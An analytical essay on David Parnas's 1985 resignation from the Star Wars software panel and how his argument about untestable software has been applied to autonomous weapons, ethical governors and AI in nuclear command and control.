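# David Parnas's 1985 "Star Wars" resignation as a precedent in debates over AI weapons

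## Parnas's resignation and his case against missile-defence software

In June 1985, the software engineer David Lorge Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He had concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system's software, and he explained why in eight short essays sent with his resignation letter. People arguing about AI in weapons have since cited him or made similar arguments without citing him.

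SDI grew out of a speech in March 1983, in which President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Newspapers called it "Star Wars". Its planners wanted at least three layers of defence, because a ballistic missile is a different target at each stage of its flight. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the final report of the panel that Parnas left, describes these stages. For the first few minutes the missile is burning fuel, so it is hot, large and fragile, and sensors find it easily. It then releases a carrier, which deploys about ten warheads, probably with decoys among them, and these coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When they come down through the atmosphere, the defence may have as little as 40 seconds to hit them. To coordinate these layers, battle-management software would have to detect the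 attack, track and identify the targets, and decide which weapon shoots at which target.

### The panel and the resignation

In *SDI*, a later essay on professional responsibility, Parnas (1988) wrote that he was invited to join the panel in May 1985. The fee was $1,000 a day. The panel had nine members according to Mohr (1985) in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, but ten according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

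Parnas was an obvious choice. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen with secret clearances. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had helped develop the battle computer program for the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. Computer scientists knew him for his work on dividing large programs into parts that people can understand separately.

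Parnas went to one meeting, spent two weeks writing position papers on the problems the panel was supposed to solve, and decided that the panel would not solve them. He sent his letter of 28 June to Commander James Offutt, the SDI official responsible for battle management. He wrote that scientists had a duty to tell the President and the public that "we have no technological magic". He expected Offutt to find experts who disagreed, and remarked that many of his own colleagues saw the programme as a pot of gold for research. According to Mohr, Offutt conceded it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough, but said that SDI was a research programme and the panel's job was to look for new ones. Offutt also thought computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

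*American Scientist* published the essays that autumn, and the Association for Computing Machinery reprinted them in December. In the introduction to *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) insisted that his conclusions came from features peculiar to SDI, "not objections to weapons development in general". He had done a good deal of defence research and had never objected to it before, so he was hard to dismiss as a pacifist. His focus on SDI also limited his claim, which did not rule out software for a fighter aircraft that crews can fly, test and fix.

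### Why software resists testing

The first essay is about software in general. Most older engineering deals with things that continuous functions describe. A small change in the load on a beam, for example, produces a small change in how far it bends, so an engineer who tests the beam at two nearby loads learns something about the loads in between. But in a digital system, one changed bit can send a program down a different branch, so passing a test on one input may be no evidence that the program works on a nearly identical input.

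Engineers can get round this in a small digital system by testing every state. In computer hardware, they can test one small circuit exhaustively and then use thousands of copies of it. Software has far more states than hardware and little of the repetition. A program that stores 100 independent yes-or-no values has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, roughly 10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

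Parnas allowed that it helps to build software from small, well-organised modules and to use mathematical logic where continuous mathematics fails. But modules interact in ways that surprise the people who wrote them, and the logical formulas that describe a real program are often harder to read than the program. He thought software becomes reliable in practice through use, as people run it, find and correct its faults, and eventually come to trust it.

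The second essay gives six reasons why that approach was not available for SDI. Later writers borrow these reasons one at a time.

A fire-control program relies on assumptions about its targets to recognise a missile, decide how often to sample the sensors and filter out noise. An enemy would control SDI's targets and decoys and could change them on the day of battle, so the assumptions might be subtly and fatally wrong. The program would also run on a network under attack, and no one could say beforehand which computers and links would still be working. Engineers knew how to build systems that keep working after losing parts, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under certain conditions, none of which SDI met: past experience predicted the failures, failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

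Parnas also argued that SDI's software could not be tested realistically, because nobody could rehearse a Soviet nuclear attack. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flight tests close to battle conditions, and faults still turn up in combat. Programmers had been able to fix other military software in the field. In Vietnam, they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers, and the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter. SDI's war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

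Parnas's last two reasons concerned deadlines and software changes. The calculations had hard deadlines, which engineers usually guarantee by working out the heaviest possible load in advance, but here the load depended on the enemy. Each sensor and weapon would also carry large programs of its own, which its makers would keep changing independently for years after the system went into orbit.

Parnas therefore concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a claim about what could be known, and it leaves open that the software might have worked. He sometimes went further. In the introduction to the essays he wrote of systems that "cannot be built", and he told the Los Angeles Times that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing. The claim about knowledge is much easier to defend, and it was enough for his purpose,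 because a president who does not know whether the defence works has to plan as though it doesn't.

### AI, automatic programming and proof

Three of the essays deal with techniques that were supposed to rescue the project. On AI, Parnas began by separating two definitions. Under the first, AI means using computers for problems that only human intelligence could solve before. He thought this a sliding label, since people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works, and the solution to one such problem seldom carries over to the next. Under the second definition, AI is a particular way of programming: study human experts, extract their rules of thumb, and write the rules into a program. This was the AI that SDI's backers mostly had in mind, and he distrusted it. Rules collected from people are inconsistent and incomplete. The programmer adds another whenever a case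 goes wrong, and ends up with something whose behaviour is hard to predict. (For SDI, of course, the cases that mattered would go wrong only once.)

Parnas argued that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the one currently in use, so somebody still had to say exactly what the program should do. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, also depended on having that specification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of under 500 lines with easily stated tasks, and they did not deal with unknown hardware failures or bad input data. The limit on program size reflected the state of verification in 1985, but the lack of a specification was a problem with SDI itself.

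John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, disagreed with Parnas. *Computing for SDI*, a draft from McCarthy's files dated July 1985, answers Parnas by name and says that "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That seems right, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas objected that the enemy would determine part of that specification.

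### The Eastport group's alternative

The rest of the panel, by then known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 and thanked Parnas, among others, for his help. It agreed with much of his case. It accepted that software of this size would contain errors and that a full-scale test would be impossible short of war. It also said that no single technique would be a "magic bullet", and that AI and program verification were among those that would not suffice by themselves. It concluded that the designs contractors had shown it were not feasible because they required software too sophisticated to build and test.

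The Eastport Study Group proposed building a different kind of system. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory. The panel wanted designers to choose an architecture that made the software easy to write, even if it wasted ammunition. Sensors and weapons would form battle groups, arranged like units in an army, and each group would work mostly independently of the others. Human commanders would still have to authorise fire. The panel ran a preliminary simulation in which weapon platforms picked their own targets during the first stage of flight, using only local data. The platforms needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence would.

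Accepting those extra shots made it possible to test the system. If the groups are independent, engineers can test one of them and infer how the whole will behave. The panel pointed out that planners already reason this way about nuclear missiles. If a missile has been on target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large salvo to arrive, even though no one has ever fired one, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

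This is the best reply anyone made to Parnas, but it holds only if the battle groups fail independently. Groups that run the same program share its mistakes. If the programmers have misjudged what a Soviet decoy looks like, every group will misjudge it at once, and no number of successful tests against the wrong decoy will have revealed the error. The panel recognised part of this problem and wanted different firms to write different versions of the software. It also asked for research into whether separate programmers tend to make the same errors, which would undermine the idea. It admitted that one kind of coordination it wished to keep, sharing out targets in mid-flight so that no region was overwhelmed, would be hard to test except by simulation.

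Parnas made a related point to a Senate subcommittee that December. He said that redundancy protects against components that fail independently but does much less about a design flaw, because every copy inherits it. He also told the senators that reliable software was possible where engineers knew the requirements and could predict and control what the software would do, as with the telephone system. Adams summarises the testimony in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

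### The MIT debate and the question of standards

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of SDI, held a debate at MIT in 1985 on whether the system's computing requirements could be met. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a well-known critic of computing's ambitions, argued that they could not. Two members of the Eastport group argued against them: Charles Seitz, who had pulled the group's report together, and Danny Cohen, its chairman. According to Bowyer's summary of the recording in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software to a specification that can't be known in advance, Seitz made the case for hierarchy, and Cohen suggested that the software's size might become an asset.

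Cohen also brought up the space shuttle, which relied on large, complex programs. Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, whereas the President cannot ask the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war. Bowyer (2002), who turned the debate into a university teaching module, summarised it in *"Star Wars" Revisited* as one side saying "We can't test it" and the other replying "We can build it", and thought that Parnas's technical argument survived. This summary is a little unfair to Seitz, who may have said little at MIT about testing but helped to write a report with a whole chapter on it.

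The two sides also judged the system against different goals. Parnas took his requirement from Reagan's words "impotent and obsolete". Seitz preferred the passage in the same speech about a long-term research programme to begin to eliminate the missile threat. The Eastport group expected early deployments only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which a defence could do even if it let some missiles through.

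Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, asked how good was good enough, and saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the kind of software SDI needed. Adams gives the example of a Soviet attack with 10,000 warheads, in which a defence that stopped 99.9 percent would still let ten through. Parnas replied to Brooks in a letter to *Computer* magazine. For the software to be good enough, he wrote, "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is", and know that it will not fail catastrophically. This requirement applies to a modest defence as well as a perfect one, but it does not rule out a defence that deters simply because the attacker cannot be sure how good it is either.

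The following summer, Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied in *Science* to letters from Parnas and the physicist Herbert Lin. Their reply, *Star Wars Software*, accused each of them of pursuing "his own crusade" and said that proposing national policy had never been the panel's job. Even if that was true, nobody could say what the software had to achieve without a policy.

### Two later objections

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a conclusion closer to Parnas's. It found a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper by the defence consultant Robert Jarrell, challenged that finding and cited Parnas among the critics. Jarrell noted that "significant" here meant only large enough to take seriously. He argued that critics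 kept attacking a centralised design that the Pentagon had dropped. The newest proposal, Brilliant Pebbles, would put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. By private estimates, the whole system would need 700,000 lines of code, compared with about sixteen million already in use in the Navy's Aegis air-defence system.

Size was never Parnas's main point, and Jarrell had a better argument. The United States relies on its nuclear missiles without ever having launched a full-scale attack to test them, so he saw no reason to hold the defence to a higher standard. The Eastport Study Group had in effect answered this four years earlier. It held that confidence in the missiles is reasonable because each succeeds or fails independently, and that a defence merits the same confidence only to the extent that its parts are independent too. Jarrell could say that Brilliant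 Pebbles came close to this, but its interceptors would still share any wrong assumptions their programmers had made about the enemy. He also cited a 1986 experiment in which a million lines of new code worked perfectly on first use, tracking and destroying a rocket. The SDI Organization ran that experiment itself, so the software did not face an enemy trying to deceive it.

Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, disputed the premise that software is unreliable by nature. Mark Halpern, who had been programming for close to fifty years, thought software the most docile tool ever made, because it never wears out and always gives identical outputs for identical inputs. He argued that programs are full of bugs because customers won't pay for better ones. His copy of Microsoft Word cost about $200, and he guessed that a thoroughly debugged one would cost nearer $2,000. He thought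 a government defending itself against nuclear attack would gladly pay the difference. In support, he cited Parnas himself, who had said in a 1999 interview that the biggest gains would come from putting old ideas into practice.

This argument has some merit, and Parnas would presumably have agreed about the customers. But software can be consistently wrong, and the worry about SDI was how it would respond to inputs nobody had seen. Halpern himself says that software becomes dependable "once some real-world experience is acquired", which Parnas said SDI could not have. Halpern's case is stronger at the end of his essay, where he concedes that fully realistic tests are impossible and argues that a defence need only be likely enough to work to deter a rational enemy, and to offer a reasonable chance against an irrational one. This is again the argument about standards, and by 2005 the expected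 enemy was a state with a few missiles.

### What became of SDI

Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the system Reagan described. By 1990 the plans had shrunk. The first phase was meant only to make Soviet planners less confident, and Brilliant Pebbles had replaced the earlier space-based interceptors. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the SDI Organization and turned it towards more limited defences. Work on missile defence continued, and Bowyer cites an estimate that total American spending had reached $100 billion by 2001, when the plans were for defence against a handful of warheads from a hostile state or an accidental launch.

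None of this quite proves Parnas right. No Soviet attack ever tested the software, and the programme had enough political and budgetary opponents without him. The smaller plans also complicate his argument. Bowyer noticed in the classroom that students who accepted that trustworthy SDI software was impossible in principle often felt that a defence against a few missiles might be feasible. Bowyer's explanation is that engineers can build in spare capacity against five warheads in a way they cannot against ten thousand. If so, the strength of Parnas's argument depends on how much of the task the enemy controls. The enemy's control remained a problem. When a whistle-blower accused the contractor TRW of overstating how well its software distinguished warheads from decoys, a review team found the programs well designed, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would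 use.

Later writers could borrow Parnas's argument without his act of refusal, or the reverse. The argument concerns software whose task an adversary helps to define, and which nobody can test realistically or repair in use. A person can take it seriously and still stay on the panel to look for a better design. Seitz stayed, and told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced SDI was either feasible or infeasible. Parnas was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who is known to have quit, and others refused on broader grounds. *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), signed by eight people at Berkeley, called the programme "deeply misguided, dangerous, and enormously expensive" and urged other scientists to join the signatories in refusing to support it. Parnas went on consulting for the Navy, and nothing in his eight essays would have obliged him to leave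 the panel if he had believed the software could be trusted.

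## Autonomous weapons and whether their software can be trusted

Jon Jacky, another computer scientist, raised technical objections to weapons programmes in the 1980s. In June 1985, the month Parnas resigned, the *Atlantic* published Jacky's article on why computing would be a serious problem for SDI. The article came out too early to draw on Parnas's resignation. Two years later Jacky published a long chapter criticising the Strategic Computing Program, through which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hoped to apply AI to weapons more generally.

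The argument revived after the invasion of Iraq. *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (Fleischman, 2015) reports that the American military had few robots in 2003 but about 12,000 on the ground and 7,000 in the air by 2011. People still decided when the armed ones fired. Critics feared that the next generation would be autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once activated. A few of these have existed for decades, such as the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The dispute is mostly about weapons that would have to tell soldiers from civilians.

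William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, cited Parnas's withdrawal from SDI as an example for his colleagues. He wanted them to refuse to build an "ethical governor", a proposed layer of software that would stop an autonomous weapon from breaking the laws of war.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the governor, and his argument starts from how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent favoured treating all of them as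 insurgents.

Arkin expects robots to follow the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clear, and it has no fear or anger. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than a soldier can, and report misconduct by the humans fighting beside it.

One of his examples is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people. Arkin partly blames "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Fleischman points to the software. The ship's system had given the airliner a tracking label that had recently belonged to a fighter coming in to land, so the crew could mistake the climbing airliner for a descending attacker. In his 2013 paper *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous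 Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman thought this error far more relevant than the crew's deference to the computer, but by 2015 he gave the two equal weight. Either way, removing the crew from the decision would have left the labelling error in place.

The governor would sit between the program that controls the robot and the parts that move it and fire its weapons. When the control program proposes to shoot, the governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking a target close to a cultural landmark, and obligations from the orders for a particular mission. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would stop the target with the least harm to anyone else. If every option would do too much harm relative to the target's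 military value, it blocks the shot. Arkin's team built a prototype and ran it in simulation.

This is ordinary logic, and a careful programmer could probably get it right. The robot's recognition software is harder to build, because it has to classify each person in view and attach a degree of certainty to each classification before the governor can apply a rule about civilians. Arkin's design assumes this software will be good enough, but he lists it among the "daunting problems" still to solve and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

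Arkin later narrowed the proposal. In a debate in *Communications of the ACM*, he supported a moratorium until researchers could establish whether such weapons would save civilians, and said he would not oppose a ban if they could not (Arkin, 2015). He would limit the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone, and use them alongside soldiers.

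### From resemblance to refusal

Fleischman's technical objection is that combat changes too fast, and in too many ways, for programmers to list in advance everything the governor would need to take into account. He cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who concluded that a formal system covering all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of both the rules and the situation, which amounts to a "God's eye view". He also cites Peter Asaro, a campaigner against such weapons, who describes the laws of war as a hodge-podge that requires people to think and seldom dictates a specific action. The objection is close to Parnas's complaint that SDI had no adequate specification, though Fleischman doesn't draw the connection.

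He also cites a mathematical result by Englert and colleagues, who constructed a situation in which one of a robot's two choices is clearly better but no algorithm can work out which. Their construction relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). The result is less damaging to Arkin's design than it sounds, because Arkin never promised that the governor would settle every case, and the design blocks the shot when the target is too uncertain.

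Fleischman then says that all such arguments "miss the main point". He thinks that even if the governor worked, it would make war seem acceptable as a permanent condition of human life. He draws on Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued on the same side as Parnas in the MIT debate on SDI. In 1976 Weizenbaum had called some uses of computers "obscene" because they substitute a machine for human respect and understanding, a kind of objection that played no part in Parnas's resignation.

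Fleischman then compares the project with SDI in one sentence, writing that the similarity between the two cases suggests that computer scientists of good conscience should "condemn and refuse to participate in" any project to build an ethical governor. He doesn't say what the similarity is. In the 2013 paper, the comparison comes straight after the argument that Arkin's goal is impossible, where it makes better sense, but Fleischman calls on his colleagues only to condemn the project. By 2015 he had added the call to refuse to participate and put the passage about permanent war between the technical argument and the comparison. Both papers mention Parnas's essays, but the resignation letter is the only work of his in either reference list.

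The resemblance alone doesn't justify refusal. Someone who doubts that the governor will work could join the project to find out, much as Charles Seitz stayed on the SDI panel to look for a better design. Fleischman needs a further premise, and he supplies one elsewhere in the paper, where he calls research on the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes autonomous weapons look legitimate. If he is right, even a governor that fails can do harm, because governments may rely on it when they decide to field weapons. Engineers who expect it to fail then have a good reason to withhold their names and their work.

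That argument is quite like Parnas's, but it depends on the governor failing. If Arkin succeeded, and everyone could see that his robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, Parnas's objection would no longer apply. Fleischman could still make his own objection, but he couldn't use SDI to support it.

Arkin tells researchers who refuse military work that if their research is any good, someone will eventually put it into a military system, and that turning down a particular source of money does not absolve them. This may be true of computer vision, which has many civilian uses, but it is much less convincing for a program that decides when a robot may kill. Arkin also says that if AI researchers declared his goal unattainable even for narrow missions, they would in effect be calling AI itself unattainable. But a researcher can expect machines to become very capable and still doubt that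 anyone could establish, before a war, that the kind of machine Arkin proposes was safe to use.

### What a test can establish

Fleischman comes closest to Parnas's reasoning in a passage that doesn't mention Parnas. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 paper by the law professors Anderson and Waxman, had opposed a ban and proposed a legal review of each weapon. The reviewers would need to test every system "to know what it can and cannot do and under what circumstances". A weapon might be lawful against submarines, where few civilians are nearby, but unlawful in a city. Fleischman replied that Anderson and Waxman had suggested no way to test these systems under conditions of war. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its military drone work, later raised a similar worry about testing.

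Fleischman's challenge is fair, but elsewhere he quotes the two lawyers' summary of the "wait and see" position as though it were their advice. They call that position "shortsighted and faulty". Their partial answer to his challenge is to restrict the weapon enough that the test resembles the use. They expect responsible states to begin with hard rules, such as a ban on firing whenever the weapon detects a person within a certain distance of the target. Engineers can test such a rule on a range.

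The number of trials a weapon passes without a failure limits how low a failure rate testers can claim. Suppose the weapon has a fixed probability *p* of making a wrongful attack each time it encounters a possible target. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers find the 95 percent upper bound on *p* by setting this expression equal to 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small. After 3,000 clean trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the weapon fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. To claim fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean trials.

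An army could probably run 3,000 trials, but making them independent and representative is harder. Running the same simulated street 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound also applies only to encounters like those in the tests. An enemy might find a disguise that the testers never considered and use it in 5 percent of encounters. If the weapon wrongly attacks in one out of five of those, it fails once in every 100 encounters overall, even if it never fails otherwise. That is ten times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out.

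Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires realistic testing to show that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". Testers can have a team play the enemy and try to fool the weapon, which is much better than testing it without an opponent, but the team can try only the tricks it thinks of. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered cuts that would roughly halve the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, leaving fewer independent people to check such work.

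### How far the comparison with SDI holds

Two of Parnas's main reasons for distrusting SDI also apply to autonomous weapons. The enemy can adapt, and nobody can fully specify the task. People who live or fight near an autonomous weapon will learn what it recognises, and some of them will change how they dress and move. The law doesn't give programmers a complete specification either. Its rule of proportionality forbids harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain, but Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that no accepted formula settles specific cases.

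SDI also differed from autonomous weapons in that it had to work the first time. An army can put a few autonomous weapons in one sector, see what goes wrong, and withdraw and repair them. Parnas thought that software becomes reliable through this kind of use. But the weapons' early mistakes harm the people near them, and engineers can repair only the faults they learn about. A missile getting through a shield would be obvious, but an army may never find out that its weapon shot a civilian.

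An autonomous weapon can also be compared with soldiers, who already decide whom to shoot and sometimes get it wrong. Missile defense allowed no such comparison, because soldiers could not have shot down thousands of warheads by hand. If soldiers made wrongful attacks in one encounter out of 100, about 300 representative trials without a wrongful attack would support a claim that the weapon was less error-prone. But Arkin's survey records what soldiers believed and admitted to, not how often they shot the wrong person, so it doesn't supply the human error rate. Soldiers also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand weapons running the same software could all make the same mistake at once.

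In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could identify legitimate targets much more easily if they were confined to narrow settings. He objects that Arkin's standard, doing better than humans typically do, assumes that consequences are what matter morally, and he supports a ban on other grounds. How far the software can be trusted depends heavily on which narrow setting is chosen. A gun that shoots at missiles over open sea avoids most of Parnas's objections, but clearing rooms, which is on Arkin's list, does not, because the enemy may have arranged the room and may be hiding among the people in it.

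### Parnas's later view of AI

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Parnas showed little interest in whether machines could behave ethically. He thought such discussions distracted people from asking "Is the machine trustworthy enough to be used?" His slides for a talk in Montreal, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), mention activists who opposed AI in weapons because they feared killer robots without morality. He said his own concerns were "very different": AI techniques would make software even less trustworthy than it already was. He therefore shared Fleischman's technical doubts but distanced himself from the moral campaign for which Fleischman had enlisted him.

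A blog post for Communications of the ACM makes more fitting use of Parnas's example. Its author supported a petition against lethal autonomous weapons but was astonished that the accompanying list of risks left out malfunction. The author recalls that Parnas left SDI because he knew its advertised goals were out of reach, not because of his politics. The post argues from this for a duty to warn the public, but doesn't ask anyone to refuse work.

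In the 2017 article, Parnas mainly criticizes heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to. He accepts them where a mistake cannot make the result wrong, for example to speed up a search that would find the answer anyway. The ethical governor fails this test even if its logic is perfect, because a wrong guess about who is a civilian leads to a wrong decision to shoot.

He also tells two old stories that are relevant to weapons, which have to work against people trying to defeat them. Around 1964 a student named Robert Dupchak built a box that consistently beat people at a coin-guessing game by remembering their past moves, but anyone who knew how it worked could beat it. A few years later Parnas examined a thesis on a program that supposedly understood drawings, and he repeatedly made it fail. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the program "was not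 designed for antagonistic users".

Parts of the article are out of date. Parnas wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks, but that conventional programs were generally more efficient. Networks now outperform hand-designed methods at recognising images and speech, and at much else. The hand-written rules he criticised in 1985 have largely given way to models that learn from examples. This answers his complaint about endless patching, although engineers who retrain a model on its latest failures are doing something similar. It also makes the lack of a specification a worse problem, because the examples now stand in for one. In a 2018 column quoted in *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019), Ted Lewis and Peter Denning wrote that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but that critical systems, among which they included fire control, will meet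 situations nobody anticipated.

AI also writes much of today's new software, and it doesn't need the exact instructions that Parnas thought automatic programming required. A person can make a vague request and get a working program because the model fills the gaps with plausible guesses. These are often good enough for a website, but in a weapon, a guess about an unusual case may decide whether someone dies, and the weapon's makers may not know that the software contains it.

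Formal verification has advanced furthest since Parnas's day, when it was applied to 500-line programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, and AI can now write many such proofs. A proof still depends on the specification, as Parnas said it would. Engineers could probably prove today that a governor never permits a shot at anyone labelled a civilian, but not that the labels are right, because nobody can state mathematically which images show a civilian.

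### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. At a New York forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, ministers and UN officials had earlier called for treaty negotiations. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

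Anderson and Waxman expected in 2013 that states would struggle even to define what a ban would cover, because autonomy enters weapons one small step at a time. They preferred that countries develop common standards through their own weapons reviews, and urged the United States to be less secretive about how it conducts them. Secrecy about testing may be hard to give up, because a government that discloses how it tested a weapon against an enemy's tricks also reveals to future enemies which tricks it didn't try.

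## AI in nuclear command and missile defence

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a government uses to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear strikes. Like SDI, it has to work in a war that nobody can rehearse. Two researchers were working on this problem before Parnas resigned. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published parts of an early paper on nuclear command in October 1984. Lin (1985), an MIT report on missile-defence software by the physicist Herbert Lin, replaced a draft that had circulated widely since February 1985. Later writers who make arguments similar to Parnas's may therefore not have drawn on his work.

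In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) refers readers to Parnas's 1985 essays on whether formal verification or automatic programming could make missile-defence software reliable. He also uses a later Parnas essay to answer the Eastport Study Group, which wanted to split the defence into nearly independent parts. A battle station working alone would have to do everything the whole system does, so it would be just as hard to test. The stations would also still affect one another, for instance when one destroyed a warhead and the noise confused another's sensors. Borning's main subject, however, is the warning systems already in service, and there he relies on their record of false alerts.

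### The alert of June 1980

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, the warning centre inside a Colorado mountain, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles on their way. A Pentagon display then showed submarine-launched missiles. About 100 B-52 crews got orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three centres conferred and cancelled the alert 3 minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

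NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and it did three days later. The computer that passed warnings from NORAD to the other centres constantly sent filler messages to test its lines. These looked like attack warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero. When a chip failed, random digits replaced the zero, and the messages carried none of the standard checks that would have caught the error.

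The officers had good reasons for doubt. NORAD saw nothing, and the displays followed no logical pattern and showed different attacks at different centres. Borning thought the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles, because people had time to use their judgement and the procedures called for confirmation from separate radars. He worried more about the same fault during a crisis, when officers would be slower to blame the computer and the Soviet Union might respond to the bombers' preparations with an alert of its own. Nobody could test the system under those conditions without creating a series of crises.

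Borning was also wary of calculations that made accidents look impossible. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system that could launch about 50 missiles on satellite warning alone, before the enemy's warheads landed. Garwin calculated that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, the risk of random noise imitating the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but pointed out that it covered only one way the system could fail. It left out, for example, the risk of launching without radar confirmation.

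### Leveson's case for conservative design

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor, has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years. Her 2019 paper on nuclear command, *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, does not mention Parnas. In it, she gives conservative engineering most of the credit for the fact that no false alarm has led to disaster. The designers who protected nuclear bombs against accidental detonation used simple mechanical devices and kept software out.

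She prefers simple designs mainly because a complex system can fail even when all its parts work. The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. As engineers expected, its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still descending.

In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used Leveson's method of analysis to look for ways the American missile-defence system might launch an interceptor by accident. The published examples use a fictional system. In one, operators can switch off every rule for dropping old radar tracks, and a mistaken command could then ready a launcher when there is no threat. In another, a command meant for a simulator could reach a live launcher in the short interval between someone switching the connection and the software detecting the change. Something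 similar had already happened at NORAD in November 1979, when a test tape of a simulated attack ran on a computer connected to the live warning system and ten fighters took off.

Leveson would ban AI from nuclear command because she sees no way, now or in the foreseeable future, to show that it can be trusted enough. She is more hopeful than Parnas about other software. The space shuttle's programs had very few errors in flight, and she expects better methods of analysis to make more complex systems trustworthy. Her account of the history is a little generous, though, since the fault of June 1980 came from careless engineering, and people caught it.

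### Lin's distinctions

Mohr's newspaper report of Parnas's resignation also quoted Lin as saying that "no program works the first time". That December, *Scientific American* published Lin's article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*. According to its summary, reliable software for the task "may be impossible".

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, would judge each use of AI separately, whereas Leveson wants a general ban. He doesn't cite Parnas. He points out that an officer whose word processor completes a sentence is already using AI in nuclear command, and nobody objects. A use is less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and someone can check it against known facts. It also helps if the rest of the system can keep working without the AI.

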